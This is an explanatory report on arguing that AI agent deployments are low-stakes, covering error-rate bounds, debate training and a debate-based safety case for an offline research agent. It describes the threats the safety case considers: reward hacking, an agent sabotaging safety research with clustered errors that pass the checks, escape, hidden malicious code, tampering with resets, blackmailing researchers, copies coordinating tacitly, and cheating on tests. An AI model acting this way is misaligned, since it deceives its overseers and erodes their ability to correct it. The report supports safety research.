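# How to show that an AI deployment is low-stakes enough for average-case safety arguments

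## Why a low error rate does not by itself make an AI system safe

An AI deployment is low-stakes if a few bad actions cannot cause an unacceptable outcome before people can correct the system. A bad action is one the developer would reject if it fully understood the action, whether the cause is a mistake or a harmful aim. The concept matters because developers' training and testing methods can support a claim about how often a system acts badly, but are much further from proving that it never will. Whether a low rate of bad actions is acceptable then depends on how much harm each one can do, which depends on where the system works and what it has access to.

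### Agents and actions

These systems are mostly AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent can edit a file, query a database or send an email itself, whereas a chatbot without tools produces text for a person to read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents act with little or no human oversight.

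Measuring an error rate requires choosing a unit to count. A common choice is the tool call, a single request from the model to a piece of software, such as a request to run a command or look up a record. Anthropic chose tool calls, sampling 998,481 of them, because it could not see how its customers had built their agents around the model. Other possible units are messages sent or lines of code committed to a project's shared history.

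An error rate depends on the unit being counted. If an agent errs on average once in 10,000 tool calls, and the errors are independent, its error rate is 0.01% per call, but about 5% of jobs that need 500 calls will contain at least one error. Counting errors per call can also miss harm that several calls cause together. For example, an agent might copy a customer list in one call and attach it to an outgoing message an hour later, and a reviewer who looked at either call alone could find nothing wrong.

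### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated deployment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and it has since spread to the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in the policies that govern their most capable models.

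Writers of safety cases often use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement offered for acceptance, such as "this coding agent cannot send customer data outside the company". An argument breaks the claim into smaller claims or links it to evidence, and explains why these are enough. Evidence supports the lowest-level claims and can include test results, proofs, calculations and expert surveys. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) also include defeaters in the diagram. A defeater is a statement that, if true, would make part of the case fail. Suppose the claim about customer data depends on the agent having no network connection, and the evidence for that is a configuration file. One defeater would be "the live machines do not use this file". The developer then has to rule it out or change the system.

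The top-level claim of a Google DeepMind safety case was that a model could not cause severe harm even if its aims were bad. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reviewers found that the supporting argument covered only harm through scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, and only in one internal deployment. They advised the company to narrow the claim or argue for the rest of it. Their objection is about scope, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists as one of the four components of any safety case, alongside objectives, argument and evidence. A safety case has to specify the conditions under which its argument holds, and the same model needs another case under other conditions.

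Feakins and colleagues also criticize more broadly how AI researchers borrowed the idea. They think too much of the work justifies a release by citing tests just beforehand that found no problem. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, of which test flights are only one part. If they are right, that is a reason to put more weight on how the system is deployed. A developer can decide in advance what an agent may access far more exactly than it can decide how a trained model will behave.

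### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

An average-case guarantee limits how often a system acts badly over many actions, but does not guarantee that any particular action is safe. A worst-case guarantee covers every action in a stated range, including those nobody thought to test. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) described the worst-case goal as avoiding "even a single catastrophic failure" in deployment. It observed that most experimental work on alignment until then had aimed for good average performance in settings where no single action was catastrophic.

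Ordinary testing estimates how often a system acts badly on average. Suppose a developer runs a million test tasks, drawn from the same mix as real use, and sees no bad actions. The standard calculation then gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about three in a million. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that a system tested on thousands or millions of inputs may process billions once it is in use. At a rate of three in a million, a billion actions would include 3,000 bad ones. The bound also doesn't rule out all of them happening in the same week.

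The same work found that developers can often forecast the severity of the worst failures in deployment from test-set scores. The researchers also trained models to make these forecasts more accurate, and in one test game the squared error fell by a factor of about 60. The forecast can still be wrong when real use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, which is the case people worry about most for an agent with wide access. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes more generally that mean performance does not capture what matters when losses have a long tail.

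### What debate training can bound

Training has a similar limit, as debate illustrates. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which aims to give accurate feedback to AI systems whose work people can no longer easily check. One AI system gives an answer, another argues against it, a judge (a person or a weaker model) decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. The opponent's argument is meant to help the judge recognise flaws it could not have found alone.

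In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate training on mathematics problems, withholding the known correct answers from the training. One model played both author and critic, and a weaker, fixed judge assessed the solutions. When they trained the model without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

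This result is encouraging, but it is an average. A quarter of the answers were still wrong, and the method does not identify which ones. The result also depended on limiting critiques to 150 words, because in early trials without a limit the critic won almost every time by writing at length. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a later study, still lists exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

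Better judges and longer training should raise the accuracy, but they would not change the kind of guarantee that debate can provide. Training pushes a model towards a higher average reward. A failure on one question in a million barely moves that average, so training barely corrects it, and training cannot correct an error that the judge reliably overlooks. Ideally, we could prove that a model obeys its specification on every input. Pfau, in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, calls this hard and says the UK government's AI Security Institute instead seeks a guarantee that holds once training has converged, together with evidence that it has. The institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), claims an upper bound on the share of outputs that are misaligned, provided the model does not deliberately underperform in training.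 They wrote that techniques at the time could not strongly support even this claim.

A bound on the error rate that held at the end of training may no longer hold when the system is given new kinds of work. The proposed remedy is online training, in which the developer keeps training the deployed model on its own recent actions, scored the same way as before. The model may behave poorly for a while after its inputs change, but it then adapts.

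*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021), which formally defined the low-stakes condition, points out that this remedy works only if each decision matters little, because otherwise the total harm done while the system adapts can be large. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes the same point about learning algorithms in general. Most algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable. The paper shows that when some mistakes are irreparable, an algorithm in the general case must either consult a mentor constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. The outlook improves if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, since the algorithm can then ask less and less often.

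### Two agents with the same error rate

Two agents that each take 1,000 actions a day and err once in 10,000 actions will each make about 36 errors a year, but the harm from those errors can differ greatly. Suppose one agent drafts internal notes. Colleagues notice most of its errors, and the worst leads to a confused meeting. The other agent has full access to a company's only database, which has no backup. Most of its errors are equally minor, but if one in a hundred destroys the data, the company has about a 31% chance of losing its database within the year.

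Halving the error rate might take months of research and would reduce that figure to about 17%. Storing a nightly backup where the agent cannot reach it would limit the worst loss to a day's data, even though the error rate would stay the same.

An average error rate can also mislead because most of the actions it covers are harmless. Anthropic had its own model classify the sampled tool calls and estimated that 0.8% of them were irreversible, typically emails to customers. An agent with that mix of actions could get one in every 80 of its irreversible actions wrong, make no other errors, and still have an overall error rate of one in 10,000. That agent would be too unreliable to trust with the database key, despite its low overall error rate.

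### The argument in two premises

The error rate, which the literature writes as ε, can still carry weight in a safety case if something else stands beside it. The argument runs:

1. The system's error rate is at most ε.
2. In this deployment, an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.
3. So the deployment is safe.

The conclusion follows from the premises if the actions counted in both are of the same kind and "safe" means free of the outcomes that the second premise covers. The premises are harder to establish, and doubts about them add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a seven-component fragment of a safety case and finds that 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. By the same calculation, a developer who is 95% sure of each of the two premises above has only about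 90% confidence in the conclusion.

Debate, testing and online training all support the first premise. This report is about the second, which depends on the deployment at least as much as on the model. The relevant facts about the deployment include what the agent is allowed to access, whether anyone can undo its work, how many actions it takes before someone checks, and who can stop it. The model also matters because a more capable agent may find a damaging action that a weaker one would have missed. A developer therefore cannot establish the second premise for one model and assume it holds for the next.

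Someone other than the model's developer may have to show that a deployment is low-stakes. Many companies deploy agents built on a model they did not train. They know their own databases and staff far better than the developer does, but they do not know the model's error rate, ε. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through this situation for an invented robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The firm could build its own argument on a safety case for the model, but the developers of the most capable models do not currently make such cases available to their customers.

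## What makes a deployment low-stakes

In 2021, Christiano called a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". The developer cares only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This requires, for example, that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. If one could, the developer might never get the chance to retrain it.

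Christiano proposed the low-stakes condition to make a research problem easier. Aligning an AI system involves finding a training objective that rewards the right behavior and making sure the system behaves well in situations unlike those it trained on. When stakes are low, online training can deal with unfamiliar situations, so most of the difficulty is in finding the objective. A researcher studying objectives can assume that stakes are low, but a developer writing a safety case has to show it. Buhl and colleagues, who built their debate-based safety case on Christiano's condition, made it a claim that needs its own evidence.

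### The formal definition

An AI system receives T inputs, one after another, and chooses an output for each. Christiano defines Uₜ(y) as the expected utility of the whole outcome if someone overrides the system at step t with the output y and an aligned model, one that acts as the developer would want, chooses every later output. The damage bound, ρ, is the largest difference that the choice of output can make to Uₜ at any step.

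The latency, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can retrain it on what it has done. Each decision can do at most ρ of damage, so the system can do at most ρk of damage before retraining. Christiano's goal is for the system's total utility over T decisions to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a fixed multiple of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks the longer the system runs. Christiano adds that the bound is only meaningful when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

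Christiano defines ρ by imagining an aligned successor. The blogger awestover, in notes on Christiano's work, wonders why the definition doesn't just use the harm each action causes. One reason is that an action can do its damage by making better outcomes permanently unreachable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Some researchers compare an agent only with the best it could do from its present position. By that standard, an agent in Hell is doing perfectly well, because nothing it does makes any difference. Christiano's definition instead attributes the whole loss to the action that led to Hell.

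In another case from awestover's notes, a catastrophe requires 100 preconditions, none of them harmful alone. The first 99 steps cause almost no loss, because an aligned successor would never take the last one, but the hundredth causes a total loss. Since ρ has to hold at every step the system can reach, the deployment is high-stakes under the definition, even though the catastrophe takes 100 actions. A developer who still wants to call it low-stakes has to argue that someone would step in before the hundredth action. A safety case therefore also needs the catastrophe threshold Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could together cause an unacceptable outcome.

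### Why losses should grow slowly

Christiano first splits the total loss into a loss for each decision. Suppose an aligned model would earn $1,000 over three decisions. If an aligned model took over after the real system's first decision, it could bring the total to only $960. After the second decision, it could still reach $960. After the third, the total is $910. The decisions therefore cost $40, $0 and $50, which add up to the $90 gap between $1,000 and $910.

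The same holds for any number of decisions. At step t, the system outputs yₜ and the aligned model would output y*ₜ. Choosing yₜ and then handing over to an aligned model is the same as arriving at step t+1 and choosing y*ₜ₊₁ there, so Uₜ(yₜ) = Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁). When we add up the losses Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ), the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the aligned model's total utility minus the real system's, which is the regret.

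This turns a question about long-run consequences into a series of one-step comparisons, which training can handle. The argument assumes that the developer has a perfect objective (it can compute U exactly) and, after each decision, uses stochastic gradient descent to adjust the model slightly in the direction that would have scored better. It also assumes that the training loss is convex, so that moving downhill from any point leads to the lowest one. Under these assumptions, a standard theorem limits the regret to a multiple of ρ√T when k is 1. Christiano expects the argument for longer latencies to be basically the same.

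The square root comes from a tradeoff in the step size η, which sets how large the model's adjustments are. Small adjustments make the model learn slowly, which adds loss proportional to 1/η. Large ones make it overshoot at every step, which adds loss proportional to ηT. Setting η to about 1/√T balances the two, so each adds about √T.

Neither assumption is realistic. Nobody can compute U exactly, because the best decision may depend on facts that no one will learn for years. Christiano therefore settles for the weaker goal of doing as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time, rather than in every possible sequence of events.

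The theorem does not apply to neural networks because their losses are not convex. Christiano replied that gradient descent's failure to find the best model hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He added that any satisfactory alignment method has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is most of what the bound requires. He called this argument heuristic, considered the experiments known in 2021 broadly consistent with it, and was prepared to change his mind if later experiments were not.

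I think the reply is reasonable for research, but it lowers the standard of comparison. A hospital that replaces its booking clerks with an agent wants to know whether the agent does worse than the clerks, and showing that the agent is close to the best model training could find would not answer that question.

The limit on damage before retraining, ρk, is much more reliable than the √T bound because it follows from the definitions of ρ and k and so holds for any system, including neural networks. A safety case that relies on ρk needs good evidence for the values of ρ and k, while one that relies on the √T bound also needs a theory of how neural networks learn.

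### When the training signal is imperfect

Real training signals, such as a judge's verdict in a debate, sometimes reward the wrong answer. Buhl and colleagues use ε' for the largest fraction of cases in which a system that has learned the debate game well still makes mistakes. More training does not remove these mistakes. If each one causes a loss of up to ρ, together they add up to at most ρε'T, and the bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε'T).

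The added term grows in direct proportion to use. Suppose an agent decides customers' refund requests, and no decision can cost the company more than $100, including any lost business. The developer retrains the agent every 1,000 decisions, so $100,000 is at risk in one retraining window. Suppose also that the training signal is wrong in one case in 1,000. Ignoring constants, the bound works out as follows:

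| Decisions (T) | Losses while learning (ρk√T) | Per decision | Losses from signal errors (ρε'T) | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 million | $100 | $100,000 | $0.10 |
| 100 million | $1 billion | $10 | $10 million | $0.10 |
| 10 billion | $10 billion | $1 | $1 billion | $0.10 |
| 1 trillion | $100 billion | $0.10 | $100 billion | $0.10 |

Over the first million decisions, the bound is $100 per decision, which is no better than assuming that every decision is as bad as possible. By 100 million decisions, the learning loss is at most $10 per decision, and it keeps falling. Signal errors add $0.10 per decision, which stays constant unless the company improves the training signal or lowers the limit on refunds.

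The developer could also reduce the learning losses in the table by rotating 1,000 copies of the model and training each copy only on its own decisions. There would be time to train each copy on its last decision before its next turn, so the delay would not add to the losses. Each copy makes T/k decisions and loses about ρ√(T/k), so the k copies together lose about ρ√(kT). For 100 million decisions, that is about $32 million, or $0.32 per decision. Signal errors would then become the larger cost after a billion decisions instead of a trillion.

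The $0.10 figure is pessimistic in one respect, because it is based on every signal error costing the full $100. Buhl and colleagues make a similar assumption in their safety case, since they have no good way to tell where the signal fails or what would follow. They mention an alternative argument, that the signal catches the most severe errors and misses mainly harmless ones. A developer could use that argument to justify a much lower figure, but would need evidence about the mistakes that its own judges overlook.

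### Weak models, unlikely harms, unimportant tasks and reversible actions

A deployment can be high-stakes even if the model is weak. On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million through ordinary trading software. According to a US Securities and Exchange Commission order, while processing 212 small customer orders, the firm's automated router sent millions of orders into the market over 45 minutes. These led to more than 4 million trades, with an average loss of only about $115 per trade.

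The mistake was to assume that existing controls would stop a malfunctioning router. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on orders immediately before they went out, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The firm's financial controls could not enforce its overall capital limits either. Emails had identified an error before the market opened, but Knight did not act on them that day. The small loss per action gave the firm little protection, because the software could take millions of actions before anyone stopped it.

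A strong model, conversely, can work in a low-stakes deployment. A model that proves difficult theorems can do little damage if its only output is a proof, checked by a computer with no other connections. The model's ability is not part of the formal definition, since ρ covers every output the system could produce, including those the model is not capable enough to find. In practice, a developer might rely on a weak model's failure to find the worst outputs, but only until the model is upgraded.

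Knight's case also shows that a deployment can be high-stakes even when its task is unimportant. Filling 212 small orders was routine, and a mistake on any one of them would have mattered little. The danger came from the software's ability to trade with the firm's money. An agent that renames photographs can be dangerous for a similar reason if it runs with an administrator's password. However, an important task can be low-stakes. An agent that searches for new cancer drugs might bring enormous benefits, while its worst suggestion wastes a week in the laboratory because chemists test every compound before any patient receives it.

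Rare failures add up at large scale, as Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). Even if the chance of harm keeps falling, it may not fall fast enough. Plaut and colleagues point out that standard learning guarantees make the average loss go to zero, whereas avoiding catastrophe requires the total chance of catastrophe to go to zero. Suppose an agent running a power grid has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a national blackout at its first decision, and that chance then falls with the square root of the number of decisions. After a million decisions, the average chance is only about two in a million per decision, but the agent has an 86% chance of having caused a blackout. A spelling checker that gets every fifth word wrong is far less reliable but still low-stakes.

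Reversible actions are closer to what the condition requires, because the ability to undo an action often reduces the harm it does. But someone has to undo it in time. If an agent enters the wrong dose in a hospital's records, staff can restore the old entry in seconds, but this doesn't help if a nurse has already given the patient the drug. And many irreversible actions are trivial. A sender can't take back an email once the recipient has read it, but if its only fault is a misspelled name, it does little harm.

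### Putting numbers on "small" and "unacceptable"

Nobody can test the claim that a small number of bad actions cannot cause an unacceptable outcome until someone has defined "small number" and "unacceptable outcome." Otherwise, a developer could answer any objection by changing the definitions. For example, if a reviewer finds a way for 20 bad actions to destroy a customer's records, the developer can reply that 20 is not a small number or that the loss is acceptable.

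Lawmakers have set numerical thresholds for one kind of unacceptable outcome. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most capable AI models, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident involving one of several listed kinds of model conduct. New York adopted the same definition when it amended its law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

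These figures suit a statute about disasters, but most companies would find a loss far smaller than $1 billion unacceptable. The refund agent puts $100,000 at risk in each retraining window. With the same ρ and k, it would be low-stakes for a large retailer that could absorb that loss, but high-stakes for a shop with $80,000 in the bank. A safety case should state whose losses it counts and how large a loss those parties can bear.

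A "small number" of bad actions must be defined over a period of time, because 50 bad actions in a minute leave people much less time to respond than 50 in a year. The relevant number is how many bad actions could occur before people notice and correct the system. The values need not be exact. Buhl and colleagues simplify by treating outcomes as either acceptable or unacceptable, and suggest that a fuller case could use probability distributions for the error rate and for Z or ρ. A developer might then make a claim that a reviewer can try to refute, such as being 99% confident that fewer than 40 bad actions could not cause a loss above $5 million.

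### Harm that builds up slowly

The low-stakes condition rules out only sudden harm. Christiano acknowledges this by imagining a world where safeguards force any big change to infrastructure or government to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people could not understand what the systems were doing. Each step would look harmless, and the situation would get worse without anyone seeing a decision worth stopping.

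Small harms can accumulate into a large loss when the training signal misses them. The regret argument limits the total loss as well as the loss in any one window, and with a perfect objective it would rule out this accumulation, because the objective would penalize each tiny harm and training would correct it. Harm that the signal misses falls under the term of the regret bound that grows in proportion to use. In the refund example, signal errors could cost as much as $100 billion over a trillion decisions, although the company could never lose more than $100,000 in a single window. No legal definition of catastrophe based on a single incident would cover that loss.

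There is some evidence that one signal misses this kind of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, but it also found signs that users' view of reality had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations.

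Sharma and colleagues also found, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received approving ratings more often than usual. A developer who retrained its chatbot on such ratings could make the problem worse with each round. They warn that single instances may seem harmless but repeated ones compound, as people act on distorted beliefs and end up in situations shaped by them.

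Other researchers describe slow harm to whole societies. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes it to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions through steady improvements in AI, even if no system ever sought power. Both scenarios are speculative, but the low-stakes condition doesn't protect against either, because a deployment could meet it every day while contributing to the decline.

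Slow harm can also undermine the condition itself, which depends on people's ability to correct the system. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests that the most consequential AI failure may be the erosion of the ways people and institutions detect, contest and correct errors. Suppose a company's agent maintains its billing software. In the first year, engineers who know the code can repair any mistake within an hour. By the fourth year, most of them have left, and nobody still there has ever restored the system by hand. The agent has the same permissions and error rate, but a mistake that once took an hour to repair might now stop the company from billing its customers for a month.

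## How many bad actions a catastrophe would take

The most detailed published argument that a particular deployment is low-stakes is in the UK AI Security Institute's safety case based on debate. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model to help with its own research, including research on making later models safe. Debate training and online training are supposed to keep the model's error rate at or below ε. The last of the safety case's four key claims is that a model with this error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this deployment. The deployment is hypothetical, so the researchers could choose one that suited the argument.

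### An offline data center

The company runs two copies of the model. One only advises researchers on which experiments to run and how to design them. It cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. The other is an agent that does the research itself, in a data center with no outside connection. Researchers send in a question, and the agent works on it for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, with unrestricted use of the machines. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the company resets the data center.

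A 12-hour run might replace one or two weeks of a person's work. Questions that depend on value judgments are out of scope, partly because human debate judges are more likely to be biased about them.

During deployment, AI debaters continue to argue about whether each of the agent's actions was the right one, and the developer retrains the model on the results every k actions. The developer also trains a "checker" version of the model to assess the finished paper, holds several debates about whether the paper is true, and uses the paper only if it passes every time.

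Key claim 4 covers only the agent. The advice-only copy needs a separate argument, because it might persuade or blackmail researchers into giving it more access, mislead them, or make them too dependent on it to do their own work well. Buhl and colleagues also call for an argument that the two copies are no more dangerous together than apart, since they might coordinate in secret, but leave both arguments for later.

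### From three threats to one threshold

The agent can affect the outside world only through what leaves the data center. It could send out a false paper, hide malicious code in the files it sends, or escape by getting a copy of itself out. Buhl and colleagues would ask experts to confirm that these are the only three threats. They work through only the first and expect that similar or different arguments could deal with the other two.

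A paper with a false conclusion could be catastrophic if the company relied on it to decide that its next model was safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this could happen even if no agent intended it. Research on whether a model is safe involves many judgments that people are bad at checking, so the agents' work and the reviews of it can contain the same undetected mistakes.

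Key claim 4 must also cover deliberate sabotage. The agent might behave badly only where a judge couldn't catch it, and its few errors could all be part of one plan. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat every remaining error as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it.

This is pessimistic about the models that researchers have tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave four frontier models work as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. But the assumption spares the developer from having to work out what the agent wants or which errors the judges miss. It only has to count errors, and the argument comes down to two subclaims:

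1. Sabotaging a paper takes at least Z bad actions.
2. The agent cannot take that many bad actions in one run.

The first subclaim rests on sabotage being hard to get through the checks. The agent could fake data, set up a misleading experiment or put a bug in the code, but the resulting paper would have to survive repeated debates. Each step towards the paper would also have to look acceptable, because the developer is training the agent on those steps. Buhl and colleagues would support this subclaim with threat modeling, in which experts work out how an attacker might proceed. They call the second subclaim straightforward, since the developer can calculate it from the error rate, the number of actions in a run (n) and Z. They give no numbers, and the answer depends heavily on what the error rate means.

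### Three readings of the error rate

Suppose the agent takes n = 1,000 actions in each run, its error rate is ε = 0.001, and a successful sabotage requires Z = 5 bad actions.

If the error rate holds within every run, no run contains more than one bad action, and the second subclaim follows by arithmetic. That subclaim would remain true as long as runs had fewer than 5,000 actions.

The error rate could also be the probability that each action is bad, independent of earlier actions. The number of bad actions in a run then follows a binomial distribution. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four bad actions are 36.8%, 36.8%, 18.4%, 6.1% and 1.5%, and the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. Out of 1,000 runs, three or four would reach the threshold. At two runs a day, a data center would complete 1,000 runs in about 16 months.

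On the weakest reading, the rate holds only on average across runs. A thousand runs then contain about 1,000 bad actions, which can be distributed in any way. If each affected run contains five, 200 runs reach the threshold and the other 800 contain no bad actions. The share of runs that reach the threshold can therefore be as high as nε/Z, or 20%. This upper limit follows from Markov's inequality and holds however the bad actions are distributed.

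The obvious way to make the deployment safer is to raise Z, perhaps by adding checks that a saboteur would have to defeat. If errors are independent, doubling Z to 10 reduces the share of runs that reach the threshold from 0.4% to about one in ten million. In the worst arrangement, it reduces the share only from 20% to 10%, because 1,000 errors can still be grouped into 100 runs with 10 errors each.

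The same pattern holds for shorter runs. Suppose the developer replaces 1,000 runs with 2,000 runs of half the length, keeping Z at 5. If errors are independent, the expected number of sabotaged runs falls from 3.6 to about 0.3. In the worst arrangement, the number stays at 200, because the total number of errors has not changed and each sabotage still requires five.

A developer therefore needs to know which reading its evidence supports. Debate training and online training control only the average, so evidence from them can't support the first reading.

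Independence is also hard to defend, because it conflicts with the worst-case assumption. An adversary choosing the errors would not scatter them at random across 1,000 runs, because most of them would then achieve nothing. The probability distribution that Buhl and colleagues suggest for ε can represent clustered errors if ε can vary from run to run, but the developer then needs evidence about how bad the worst runs are.

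### Why errors cluster

An AI agent's errors cluster even when it isn't plotting anything. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents on programming, computer-use and science tasks. In the programming and computer-use runs, every step was labelled correct or incorrect. In programming, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

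Many later mistakes are consequences of earlier ones. An agent that misunderstands how a program works will write code that fails, then try to fix parts that were never broken. Rahman and colleagues used AI judges to separate new mistakes from those caused by earlier ones, and found that the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

Two other studies support this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that the original fault typically occurred about 18% of the way through a failed run. In a run of 1,000 actions, that would leave about 820 actions over which the consequences could spread. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that, on three standard tests of agents, those that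 kept repeating or building on their own earlier mistakes accounted for roughly 20% of failures in research questions, 33% in simulated online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks.

The programming figures allow a rough estimate between the two extremes. If a bad action is followed by another 40.4% of the time, and the overall rate of bad actions is still one in 1,000, about 4% of runs would contain five or more bad actions. That is 11 times the share expected if errors were independent. About one run in 700 would contain ten or more.

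| How the error rate of 0.001 holds | Runs with 5 or more bad actions | Runs with 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Within every run | None | None |
| On average, with independent errors | 0.4% | 1 in 10 million |
| On average, clustered like programming mistakes | 4% | 0.14% |
| On average, in the worst arrangement | Up to 20% | Up to 10% |

The estimate assumes that bad actions would cluster as ordinary mistakes do, but deliberate sabotage could cluster more or less. It also assumes a far lower error rate than the agents in the study had. The study's figures imply that the agents got about one programming step in 20 wrong, though most of these mistakes would be useless to a saboteur.

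An agent may also behave badly more often on some tasks than on others, which the step-by-step figures do not fully capture. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. If one research question in 500 were impossible in the same way, the overall error rate could stay low even though the agent was highly unreliable on that question, and the developer might not know in advance which question it was.

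Developers can measure some of this clustering by counting the errors in each test run. If the counts vary much more than they would if errors were independent, the binomial calculation is too optimistic. But this only works for detected errors, and key claim 4 is mainly about undetected ones. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading AI models to find the first mistake in each run, and the best of them succeeded in 26.8% of programming runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model trained for the task did better, so detection may improve.

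### When errors add up across runs

All these calculations treat each run separately. If bad actions could accumulate across runs, an agent that averaged one bad action per run would reach five in two and a half days. The reset is meant to prevent this, and Buhl and colleagues list several ways it might fail.

The most direct risk is that the agent interferes with the reset, or with the online training that keeps its error rate low. The company might also neglect its own procedures, so Buhl and colleagues suggest regular checks by outsiders. When a commenter on the online version doubted that the setup would hold up against a persuasive model, they agreed that key claim 4 was the weakest part of the safety case. They explained that they had treated it as a stop-gap because they hoped to extend the work to high-stakes deployments, where the argument would look quite different. They still expected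 a period in which other safeguards could handle these problems and debate could catch subtler sabotage.

Even a perfect reset leaves some connections between runs. The papers have already left the data center, researchers base their next questions on them, and retraining carries lessons from one run into the next. A model could use any of these to build on its earlier work.

Copies of a model may be able to coordinate without communicating. In a standard puzzle, two people who cannot communicate each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. People often succeed by choosing a number that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 language models on similar problems, including 28 questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the instructions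 were only to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. Models from the same family matched even more often, because their answers were less varied.

This is weak evidence that copies of a model could carry out a joint plan. When instructed to coordinate, the models did worse than people on the Nottingham questions, particularly where the natural choice depended on culture. Giving them more time to reason did not help, and one model often deliberated at length and then chose whichever option came first in a shuffled list.

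But errors can add up without a plan. Suppose an agent tends to leave out the same awkward comparison whenever it evaluates a safety technique. Five runs would produce five papers that agree, and researchers might take the agreement for confirmation. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research because the agents share their weights, training and data. They add that a company could reach a badly wrong conclusion even if every paper were correct, by treating related findings as independent. A catastrophe would then require no bad actions inside the data center.

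A deliberate saboteur could exploit the same weakness by producing work that is misleading but contains no false claims. A debate about whether a paper contains false claims would not necessarily catch this. Buhl and colleagues reply that debates about individual actions reduce the risk, and that resets make a long campaign harder to coordinate. They concede that other methods may be necessary.

*Unexploitable search*, a proposal from the same institute, describes one such method. Many research questions have several good answers, and an agent can choose among them to serve a hidden aim without giving a bad one. For example, it could recommend sound experiments but always leave out the ones that might expose it. The method is meant to make these choices unpredictable, so that they cannot all serve the same aim.

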